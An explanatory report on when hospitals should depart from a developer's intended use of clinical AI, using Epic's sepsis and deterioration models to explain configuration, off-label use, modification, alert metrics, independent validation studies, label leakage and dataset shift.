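# When Should Deployers Override a Developer's Intended Use of an AI System?

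## What is an AI system's intended use, and what counts as overriding it?

The intended use of an AI system is the purpose for which its developer, the organisation that builds and supplies it, offers it to others. It also includes the users, the patients or other subjects, and the working conditions that the developer has in mind. A deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work, overrides the intended use when it departs in any way from that use or from the developer's instructions, or decides to disregard a limit the developer has stated. We start with hospitals because hospital medicine has the most developed rules on the subject.

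Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert. Sepsis is the body's extreme response to an infection, and without fast treatment it can quickly lead to organ failure and death. At least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year, and at least 350,000 of them die in hospital or are discharged to hospice care, according to *About Sepsis*, a page from the US public health agency, the CDC.

The alert comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records and had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic released the first version of its sepsis model (ESM v1) in 2018 and a rebuilt version (ESM v2) in 2022. Both read the patient's record every 15 minutes and produce a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches a set threshold, an alert prompts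 the clinician to consider treatment. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic figures showing that, by August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using ESM v2 and more than 100 organisations were still using ESM v1. Epic also supplies a broader score, the Epic Deterioration Index (EDI), for the risk that an inpatient will need intensive care or die.

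After a few months, the hospital's staff want changes. The nurses are getting too many alerts, so somebody proposes a higher threshold or a rule that silences repeat alerts for eight hours. Somebody else would rather switch the model off. The data team notices that the scores don't match the risks it observes, and offers to rescale the scores or retrain the model on the hospital's own records. The maternity ward asks for the alert too. A manager who is short of intensive care beds starts using the score to decide who gets one. Some of these changes are overrides and some are not, depending first on what the developer has specified.

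### Who writes the intended use, and where to find it

The developer defines an AI system's intended use. In American law, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for a product's labelling. Labelling claims, advertising, spoken or written statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all be evidence of that intent. A firm's knowledge that clinicians use its device for another purpose does not by itself make that purpose an intended use. A hospital therefore cannot change the intended use just by routinely using the device for something else, even if it does so openly.

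European law uses the terms "intended purpose" and "provider" for roughly what this report calls intended use and developer. The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines the intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in the instructions for use, the sales material and the technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. The act uses "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for departures from that purpose that a provider should anticipate.

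Whether a use counts as an override can depend on the wording of the intended use, as two sepsis products show. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, cleared a sepsis alert from the company Bayesian Health. Its intended use covers adults from the moment they arrive in the emergency department or enter the hospital until they leave acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis (FDA, 2026). Health care providers are to consider the alert alongside their own assessment and laboratory data, and never use it as the sole basis for a judgement. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA (2024) authorised two years earlier, also concerns sepsis within 24 hours, but it is only for patients in whom a clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture. Scoring every adult who comes through the emergency department would therefore override the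 ImmunoScore's intended use, although it is the ordinary use of Bayesian Health's product.

For products of this type, the FDA also requires labelling that covers the data behind the model, the study sites, the method for deciding who really had sepsis, the results, and the situations in which the device may perform below expectations. Some developers supply less. *How AI should be used in radiology*, a review of commercial radiology products, found that a significant number had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use, which makes accidental off-label use more likely. *SMART*, a proposed documentation format, is meant to fix this by giving exclusions their own fields. Its example card describes a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease in adults aged 40 or over with a confirmed diagnosis, and excludes using the model to make that diagnosis.

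The published record on the Epic models is rather scattered. Epic lists accuracy figures in its documentation, but Wong and colleagues' source for Epic's figures on the second sepsis model is a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from the company. Epic also had not made the EDI's structure or training procedure public when researchers tested it at Michigan Medicine for *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*. A hospital using these models may have to piece together their intended use from documentation, contract terms and advice Epic gives during installation.

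For general-purpose software, the equivalent document is often a usage policy. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but a company's employee uses it to screen CVs anyway.

### Configuration, off-label use and modification

A hospital is configuring an AI system, not overriding its intended use, when it uses the settings the developer offers and stays within the developer's stated limits. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of ESM v2 but leaves the final figure to each health system. Letting each system choose makes sense because, in the four health systems that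 Wong and colleagues studied, the score that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 in one and 37 in another.

Off-label use means applying an unaltered system to patients, or for a purpose, outside its intended use. The maternity ward's request may well be off-label, and the manager's use of a sepsis score to ration beds is. British government guidance, *Off-label use of a medical device* (2023), applies the term more broadly, to any use other than the one in the manufacturer's instructions, and warns that such use is at the user's own risk. The narrower sense is more helpful for AI, because a hospital that uses an unchanged model on new patients needs to check different things from one that changes the model.

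Changing the model, or the inputs it receives, is modification. Whether retraining counts as modification depends more on the developer's permission than on the technique. Epic built ESM v2 so that a hospital could tune its parameters on local historical data, and all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study did so before switching it on. That is configuration, even though it changed the model. If a hospital's data team refitted the model by its own procedure, it would be modifying it. The British guidance makes the same distinction for physical devices, noting that manufacturers design some of them to be modified and supply instructions for doing so. "Local adaptation" means fitting a system to one site by either route.

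Rescaling works the same way. A data team may have no access to a proprietary model's parameters, but it can still apply its own formula to the score before it is used for alerts. This is a modification unless the developer provides for it, and a team can easily make it without realizing that it is one.

Switching the model off fits none of these headings. A statement of intended use sets out what a system is for and does not oblige anyone to run it. (It may still be a serious decision. Wong and colleagues would have liked to test both sepsis models silently, with clinicians unable to see either score, and could not, because the hospitals depended on them for care.)

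Changes to an AI system can also be classified by whether they narrow or widen its use. A hospital narrows the use of an alert when it switches the alert off, silences repeats, raises the threshold or confines the alert to one department. It widens the use when it lowers the threshold or applies the alert to a new group of patients or a new decision. Retraining and rescaling can do either. A hospital that narrows the use stays within the patients and purposes the developer had in mind, while one that widens it may be using the system where nobody has measured its performance. Narrowing can still do harm, because any alert it removes may have been correct.

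### Stated limits and contraindications

American device labelling distinguishes uses outside the label that nobody has tested from those that were tested with bad results. Under the FDA's *Device Labeling Guidance #G91-1 (Blue Book Memo)* (1991), a contraindication describes a situation in which the risk of use clearly outweighs any possible benefit, and developers are to list "known hazards and not theoretical possibilities". Where evidence for some group is missing, the label is to state that safety and effectiveness in that group "have not been established". Aycock's *The Risk of Using a Device Off-Label Versus Contraindicated* describes the risks of off-label use as unknown and those of contraindicated use as known. The U.S. Code's *Practice of medicine* (2024) leaves practitioners free to use a legally marketed device for any condition, but that freedom is not evidence that a particular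 use is safe.

Some limits on an AI system's use fall between missing evidence and a formal contraindication. Bayesian Health's limits reflect missing evidence, because it has not validated its alert in children, in labour and maternity units, in patients within 90 minutes of surgery, or in trauma patients whom staff have not yet stabilised. Epic tells hospitals to disregard ESM v2 scores in the first hour of evaluation for any patient without a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, because its internal studies found those scores highly variable. Nobody calls this a contraindication, but it rests on an observed fault, and a hospital would need a much better reason to ignore it than to try Bayesian Health's alert on an untested ward. Hospitals have reason to be tempted, because between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases at the four health systems met the criteria inside that first hour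 with no blood count, so the model had no usable score for them.

### How to measure an alert

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the alert flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the alert does not flag. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. In one validation of the EDI that Patel and colleagues tabulate, a threshold of 41 gave a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 91%, while a threshold of 54 gave 24% and 98%. The higher threshold avoided most of the false alarms that occurred at 41, but it missed about three-quarters of the patients who deteriorated.

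A nurse looking at an alert has a different question, which is how likely this patient is to have sepsis. The answer is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. It depends on sensitivity (Se), on specificity (Sp) and on p, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The top line is the true alerts as a share of all patients. The bottom line adds the false ones.

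Bayesian Health's study supplies real counts. It covered 7,732 hospital encounters, of which 233 involved sepsis, so p was about 3%. The alert flagged 185 of the 233, a sensitivity of 79.4%. It correctly left alone 6,715 of the 7,499 encounters without sepsis, a specificity of 89.5%, and wrongly flagged the other 784. That makes 969 flagged encounters with 185 true ones among them, and a PPV of 19%. (The sensitivity fell short of the target set before the study, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 80%. The FDA cleared the product on the totality of its performance.)

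The alert's PPV depends on how common sepsis is among the patients, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a unit where 10% have sepsis, 1,000 patients include 100 cases. The alert flags 79 of them, along with 94 of the other 900 patients, so its PPV is 79 out of 173, or 46%. In a unit where only 1% have sepsis, the alert flags 8 of the 10 cases and 104 patients who do not have it. The PPV drops to 7%, which means that the same software is now wrong in more than nine out of ten alerts.

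The calculation is slightly oversimplified, because sensitivity and specificity usually change too when the patients change. Among Wong and colleagues' sites, MetroHealth in Cleveland had less than half as much sepsis as the University of Michigan but a higher PPV (20% versus 13%), because the model's specificity was much higher there.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a model's performance without reference to any threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is useful for comparing models, but it does not show how many false alarms a ward will get.

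The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies: of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 should turn out to have the condition. Tuttle and colleagues point out that an ESM v2 score is not a probability in this sense. When they tested the model at Tufts Medicine, a network of three hospitals around Boston, the PPV at a threshold of 25 was 14.5%, so a doctor who read "25" as a 25% risk would have substantially overestimated the risk. Recalibration corrects this by rescaling the scores. If the formula always keeps a higher score above a lower one, the patients' ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

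### What the developer's evidence covers

A developer's safety evidence consists largely of measurements like these. Each describes one version of a model, used on specific patients in a specific workflow, with one definition of the condition and one threshold.

The definition of sepsis is the easiest of these to overlook. Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, a consensus definition that combines organ dysfunction with suspected infection. They inferred suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with sepsis whom nobody treated would not count as a case. Bayesian Health had physicians review every chart that automated screening could not clear. It also counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so some of the 185 successes may have been alerts about patients who were already septic. Counting those alerts is fine for a hospital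 that wants confirmation, but 79.4% is probably too high a figure for one that wants early warning.

The changes that the hospital was considering disturb different parts of this evidence.

| Change | Kind | Direction | What the developer's figures no longer cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a threshold the developer permits | Configuration | Wider if lower, narrower if higher | Sensitivity, specificity and PPV at the old threshold; the AUROC stands |
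| Silence repeat alerts through the developer's settings | Configuration | Narrower | The workflow: how many alerts staff see, and when |
| Switch the model off | None of the three | Narrower | Nothing, but patients lose any benefit |
| Rescale the risks with a local formula | Modification | Neither | Calibration, and any threshold on the old scale; the AUROC stands if ranks do |
| Retrain with the developer's tool | Configuration | Neither | The model version, and so every figure for the old one |
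| Retrain without the developer | Modification | Neither | The same, with no tested procedure behind the new version |
| Run it on patients outside the intended use | Off-label use | Wider | The patients: PPV certainly, the other measures very likely |
| Use the score for a new decision | Off-label use | Wider | The outcome, the threshold and the workflow |

A hospital can therefore lose evidence by configuring a system, even though configuration overrides nothing. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts for a period after one fires, having found in a simulation that an eight-hour silence substantially cut the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues modelled the same eight hours at Tufts. Judging each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, they measured an AUROC of 0.62 without silencing and 0.53 with it, barely better than chance. Their explanation is that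 patients who eventually develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then suppresses the alert that would have come at the right time. The same model on the same patients had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used only the highest score from each hospital stay (for septic patients, the highest in the eight hours before onset), so the choice of what to count made more difference than most changes a hospital could make to the software.

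Narrowing the patient group can also cause problems, because a developer's figure is an average over everyone in its study and may not hold for a subgroup. If Tufts had limited the alert to patients over 69, who have the most sepsis, it would have stayed well within the intended use. But the AUROC in that group was 0.75, and the specificity was 68%, compared with 88% overall.

Using a score for a new decision departs furthest from its intended use. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes how Stanford Hospital uses the EDI on its wards. The hospital chose a threshold of 65 after a local study, and an alert there prompts a structured huddle between nurse and physician. *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients* tested whether the same index could predict death within 48 hours among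 cancer patients in intensive care. These patients had already experienced one of the events the EDI predicts, transfer to intensive care. The score still carried some information, averaging 62.6 in patients who died and 53.5 in those who survived, but scores in each group had a spread of 15 to 17 points, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The average score among patients who died was also below Stanford's threshold.

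## How well did Epic's sepsis and deterioration models work as supplied?

A hospital's case for overriding a developer often starts with the suspicion that the product does not work as described, and hospitals had good reason to suspect this of ESM v1. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters that took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic told customers that the model's AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Independent researchers later got lower figures at nearly every hospital they studied, although part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. These results no longer apply to hospitals that have moved to ESM v2, but more than 100 organisations were still running ESM v1 in August 2025.

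### The Michigan study of 2021

In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of ESM v1 in JAMA Internal Medicine. They described it as the first independent validation of the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The test covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The researchers left out hospitalisations in which the model's alerts could have reached staff, so the alerts could not have changed patients' care.

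The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the figure of at least 0.76 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic suggested, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. The AI Incident Database gives the counts behind those percentages, which better show what staff would have faced.

| Hospitalisations | With sepsis | Without sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model raised an alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
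| Model stayed silent | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 1,709 cases and raised 6,128 false alarms. Staff who checked each flagged patient once would have examined about eight patients for every case they found. If they had checked every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case.

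The study also reported a negative predictive value of 95%, meaning that 95% of patients without an alert did not develop sepsis. But 93% of all hospitalisations were free of sepsis, so the absence of an alert lowered a patient's risk only slightly, from 6.6% to 5.4%.

Clinicians caught many of the patients the model missed. Of those 1,709 patients, 60% still received timely antibiotics, which the researchers defined as before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model also flagged 183 septic patients who did not get timely antibiotics. Several accounts misreported this result. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*, for example, says the model identified just 7% of the septic patients whose antibiotics were late. But 183 is 7% of all 2,552 septic patients. If 40% of the 1,709 missed patients also had late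 antibiotics, that adds about 680, for a total of roughly 870 late-treated patients. The model flagged 21% of them, which is still poor but three times the reported figure.

Epic cited the same number in its defence. In a statement to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, the company argued that ESM v1, running in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". That is a fair point, but the count does not establish that an alert would have sped up anyone's treatment, and staff would have had to work through nearly 7,000 alerts to reach those 183 patients.

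### Epic's reply

Epic objected mainly to the threshold, calling the researchers' set-up a "hypothetical configuration", Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said a threshold of 6 might suit a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, while attending physicians and nurses would do better with a higher one. But *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Michigan Medicine's operations committee had picked 6 for its alerts, and that Epic recommended a range of 5 to 8. The hospital was therefore following the developer's advice, and the study measured the model roughly as a customer would have received it.

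Raising the threshold would have cut false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of cases and would have missed more. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023, compared ESM v1 with simpler bedside scores and tested higher thresholds. At thresholds of 8 to 10, the model's specificity improved, EHRIntelligence reports, but it missed a larger share of cases and was slower than the simpler scores. Clinicians had typically acted on a suspected infection 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached those thresholds.

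Epic also objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. This does not explain the low AUROC, because changing the threshold or rescaling the scores without changing the patients' ranking would have left it the same. Hospitals also could not refit ESM v1 to their own patients, because its coefficients were static, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). Tuning could have helped if it had uncovered a fault in the inputs, such as a laboratory result stored under an unexpected name in the local record, but Epic named no such fault in its statements to the trade press.

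Epic had a better case on secrecy. It pointed out that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and its inputs, and that accuracy figures were on a website open to customers. But those figures were not an independent check on whether the model worked, because Epic had chosen what to measure and report. Singh said in ContagionLive's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* that it is hard to know how far to trust a confidential information sheet without independent evaluation. *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* (Habib, Lin and Grant, 2021), an editorial published with the Michigan study, concluded that hospitals should pay for data scientists who can do such checks, much as they pay clinicians to adapt national guidelines to local patients.

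### The dispute over billing codes

The disagreement is also about what the two AUROCs measured. Epic counted patients as septic if their hospital billed for sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh criticises both choices in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing practice varies between hospitals and even between services in one hospital, so billing codes don't reliably identify who had sepsis. Dating the onset from the clinician's response produces a model that predicts when clinicians will notice sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

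The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by clinical criteria. They counted a patient as septic if the patient met the CDC's surveillance definition, or had a relevant diagnosis code together with two signs of systemic inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours.

Singh added that Epic "isn't wrong" in its analysis. There are arguments for defining sepsis by billing codes, which are easy to obtain and available at every American hospital. Clinical criteria have their own problems, since specialists still argue over the definition of sepsis, and the Michigan definition relied partly on billing codes. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 could both be accurate, because they measure performance against different definitions of sepsis.

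Epic told TechTarget that ESM v1 was meant to find patients with sepsis whom clinicians might otherwise miss. If nobody recognises a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably never bills for it, and the patient enters the training data as an example of someone without sepsis. Training then pushes the model to give low scores to the patients it was meant to find. An AUROC calculated with the same billing-based definition could not have exposed this problem. Epic later trained ESM v2 on the Sepsis-3 definition instead.

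### Antibiotic orders as a predictor

A second, closely related problem with ESM v1 was that its inputs included antibiotics. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which gives each item in the patient's record a weight, adds them up and converts the total into a score. The penalty keeps the weights small, which limits the effect of quirks in the training data. Patients with sepsis nearly always get antibiotics, so an antibiotic order is good evidence of sepsis, and a regression that includes such orders will normally give them a positive weight.

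Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at two o'clock, suspects sepsis, and orders a blood culture and an antibiotic. The model's next update includes the order, and the score crosses the alert threshold. At three o'clock the patient's test results come back and the record meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who compares the time of the alert with the time of onset will credit the model with predicting sepsis early, even though the alert only interrupted the doctor with something they already suspected.

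Researchers call this label leakage, because the inputs contain information about the answer. Removing antibiotics from the model would not stop it completely. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist who worked on the study by Kamran and colleagues, says she suspects that several kinds of health data encode clinicians' suspicions. Clinicians usually order a blood culture, for example, only when a patient already seems ill.

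To find out how much of the model's accuracy came from leakage, Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (which measures a sign of poor circulation) for each septic patient. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time cutting off the scores at a different point in the hospital stay.

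| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | PPV at a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay, including after the onset of sepsis | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row almost matches the 2021 result. The bottom row is the relevant one for early warning, and there the model was useless. About 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same rate as among all patients, so staff would have done as well by picking patients at random.

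Leakage is probably not the whole explanation for the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Any model will do worse early in a stay, when there is less information. Kamran and colleagues checked this by building a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 reflects the difficulty of the task, leakage might account for the remaining 0.06 or so of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The scoring method may also have contributed. Each patient was represented by their highest score in the period. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 86 hours, so they often had much longer to reach a high score than septic patients, half of whom met the criteria within five hours. This could explain why the Epic model's AUROC fell slightly below 0.5. The early warnings were still poor,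 and taking antibiotics out of the formula would not have been enough to make them good.

A test order is also an imperfect sign that somebody has recognised sepsis, because doctors order lactate tests for other reasons too. A lactate order was the first of the four signs to appear in 47% of the septic hospitalisations. When the researchers instead counted scores up to the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids), the AUROC was 0.55, which is slightly better but doesn't change the conclusion.

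ESM v1 did better in one respect in a later comparison, when Wong and colleagues ran it silently beside ESM v2 in four health systems. Its AUROC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, slightly exceeding the top of Epic's range at one site. But its PPV was only 7% to 14% at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. When the researchers moved the time cut-off from the onset of sepsis back to the first sign that clinicians had recognized it, ESM v2 remained moderately accurate but ESM v1 did not.

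### Two county emergency departments

Michigan Medicine is a large academic centre whose patients may be unusually complicated. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested ESM v1 in a different setting, the emergency departments of two public hospitals in Houston. They included all 145,885 adult visits in 2023, and used Epic's recommended threshold of 6 and the Sepsis-3 definition.

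The alert appeared in 7,183 visits, and in 2,253 of these the patient developed sepsis at some point in the hospital stay. This PPV of 31% was much better than Michigan's 12%. Another 3,180 septic patients had no alert, so the sensitivity over the whole stay was 41.5%.

The model's measured performance was far worse when timing was taken into account. Half of the alerts in septic patients came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes. Epic had told TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did, though four hours was the maximum. Ostermayer and colleagues calculated a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% when they counted only alerts followed by sepsis within six hours.

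Those last two percentages need some caution because they are based on 550 timely alerts, while the same paper's timing analysis puts 1,126 alerts in the six hours before sepsis. The 14.7% sensitivity also excludes the 1,703 septic patients whose alerts came at the wrong time. Of all 5,433 septic patients, the model gave timely warning for 10% using the lower count, or 21% using the higher.

The alert was also live throughout, unlike in the 2021 Michigan study. Clinicians who saw it may have responded by ordering cultures and antibiotics, and this study counted patients as septic only if they had both orders. An alert could therefore help create a case that was then counted as a correct prediction. This would tend to inflate the model's measured performance, so the true figures may be even lower.

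### The Deterioration Index

Epic's broader score, the EDI, has a better record. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of it, covering 15 patient groups and 542,983 encounters, and found an average AUROC of 0.79. When they pooled Epic's own reported results from three sites the same way, they got 0.80. They made the same comparison for Epic's other widely studied models.

| Model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in independent studies | Lowest and highest independent result |
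|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 |
| Sepsis Model, first version | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 |

Epic's figure was higher than the independent average in every comparison, by 0.01 to about 0.15. Patel and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including models fitted too closely to their original data, different patients and changes over time. None of these requires bad faith by Epic. The reviewers also suspect that unfavourable studies are less likely to be published, which would make even the independent averages too high.

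The EDI may have held up when the sepsis model didn't partly because of the outcomes they predict. A transfer to intensive care or a death has a time in the record, and two hospitals will largely agree on whether it happened. With sepsis, there is much more room for the developer and deployer to be counting different things.

Still, an accurate average is of limited use to any one hospital. In a 2024 study by Edelson and colleagues, the EDI's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. Patel and colleagues calculated that 97% of the variation between EDI results was beyond what chance would produce. The model might have performed better or worse at a given hospital than Epic's figure of 0.80, and the hospital could not tell which without testing it on its own patients.

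A model with a good AUROC can also produce many false alarms. In the Yale study, the EDI's PPV was 6% at a threshold of 41, or about 16 false alerts for each true one, and still only 14% at a threshold of 54. These percentages probably describe individual scores, not patients. At a threshold of 41, a PPV of 6% with the reported sensitivity of 50% and specificity of 91% implies an event rate of about 1%, yet between 1.3% and 5.5% of patients at those hospitals went to intensive care. The PPV per patient would most likely be higher, so the Yale figures are probably not comparable with the 12% for ESM v1 in Michigan, which was calculated per hospitalisation.

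### The Deterioration Index in COVID-19

In early 2020 hospitals began to fill with COVID-19 patients and needed to know which of them would get worse. The EDI was already running in the hospitals' health records. Using it for these patients did not clearly break any stated limit, since they were still hospital inpatients and the outcome was still intensive care or death. But Epic built the EDI before COVID-19 existed, so none of its original evidence covered such patients, and the hospitals were in much the same position as one that uses a model off-label.

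Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021) tested the EDI on 392 COVID-19 patients at Michigan, and Patel and colleagues list the result as an AUROC of 0.79. In *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, Cummings and colleagues compared 607 patients with COVID-19 to 21,740 without it and found an AUROC of 0.80 in both groups. This suggests that the EDI discriminated as well in patients with the new disease as in other patients.

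Mu and colleagues (2022) investigated whether chest X-rays could improve such scores. In their 500 COVID-19 patients, the EDI's result was only 0.63, its lowest in any of the seven studies. The confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.68, well below the results of the other two studies, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The way the researchers selected patients may have made them harder to tell apart. A hospital that had read only the two favourable studies would have had no warning of such a low result.

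Patel and colleagues rate the study by Singh and colleagues as having a high risk of selection bias because it included only COVID-19 patients. That rating makes sense in a review of how the EDI performs on inpatients in general, but the restriction makes the study relevant to a hospital that wants to use the EDI on COVID-19 patients.

The results also show that a new population can change how reliable an alert is even when its AUROC stays the same. At a threshold of 69, the index caught 39% of the Michigan COVID-19 patients who deteriorated, with a PPV of 74%, far higher than the other figures here. But 26% of those patients deteriorated, compared with about 4% of the patients without COVID-19. The PPV implies that a score of 69 or more multiplied the odds of deterioration by about eight. If the same multiplier applied to patients without COVID-19, the PPV would be about 26%. Much of the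 apparent success therefore came from the patients being so ill. If a hospital had set its threshold during the pandemic and kept it afterwards, its alerts would have become far less reliable without any change to the software.

### From predictions to patients

All of these studies measured prediction, not whether the models helped or harmed patients. The 1,709 missed cases in Michigan do not amount to 1,709 harmed patients, since most of them received timely antibiotics anyway. Kamran and colleagues point out that false alarms could do harm by leading to unnecessary antibiotics or drawing staff away from patients the model had not flagged, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

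Evidence about patients is thinner and mixed. Epic (2019) reported that Lee Health, a Florida health system, had cut its sepsis mortality by 20% since 2015 with the help of a predictive model. But that period starts about three years before the release of ESM v1, and the programme also included a treatment protocol and a checklist, so at most part of the drop was due to the model. Healthcare Innovation mentions another study that Epic cited, in which sepsis deaths among 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina were 4% lower with the system. This is an association, and sepsis care may have been improving for other reasons. The Hospitalist (2022) reports that Daniel Burgin of Louisiana State University found that ESM v1 made little difference to how soon just over 200 septic emergency patients got antibiotics, though a study of that size could easily miss a modest benefit.

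The best evidence in Epic's favour comes from a randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which Healthcare IT News covered in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* a few months after the Michigan study. Emergency patients whose alerts were visible to staff got antibiotics sooner. This result is compatible with a low AUROC, since even a mediocre alert can help if it makes staff act faster on a patient they were already worried about. MetroHealth also sent the alerts to pharmacists, who could speed up delivery of the drugs, so the trial tested the model together with that response. It did not test the model in a hospital that sends alerts only to busy doctors.

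## Why does a model that worked for its developer fail at another hospital?

Training fits a prediction model to the patients, records and habits of the hospitals that supplied the data. Another hospital will differ in some of these, so the model can do worse there even if nobody changes the software and everyone follows the instructions. This happens well beyond Epic's products. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model for rheumatoid arthritis whose AUROC fell from 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital.

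The general name for the problem is dataset shift. Let X stand for everything the model reads from the record (age, temperature, laboratory results, orders) and Y for the outcome, here whether the patient develops sepsis. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two. Dataset shift is a change in P(X, Y) between the data used for training and the setting where the model is in use, according to Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, which describes a software library for studying such changes. The joint distribution can be split in two ways:

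P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of patient records. P(Y | X) is the risk of sepsis for a patient with a given record. P(Y) is the prevalence of sepsis, the share of all patients who have it. P(X | Y) is the mix of records among patients with sepsis and among those without it.

In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a hospital may have older patients than the developer's, while an 80-year-old with a given set of results runs the same risk at both. Each prediction is as good as before, but the hospital relies heavily on predictions for 80-year-olds, and the model may have been trained on few of them.

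In a prevalence shift (or label shift), P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. Infections might become more common in winter, while septic patients look the same as they did in summer. The model still ranks patients equally well, so its AUROC doesn't change, but its predicted risks become wrong. Suppose a model is well calibrated at a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, and it predicts a 20% risk for one patient. At a hospital where only 2% have sepsis, a patient with the same record has a risk of about 6%.

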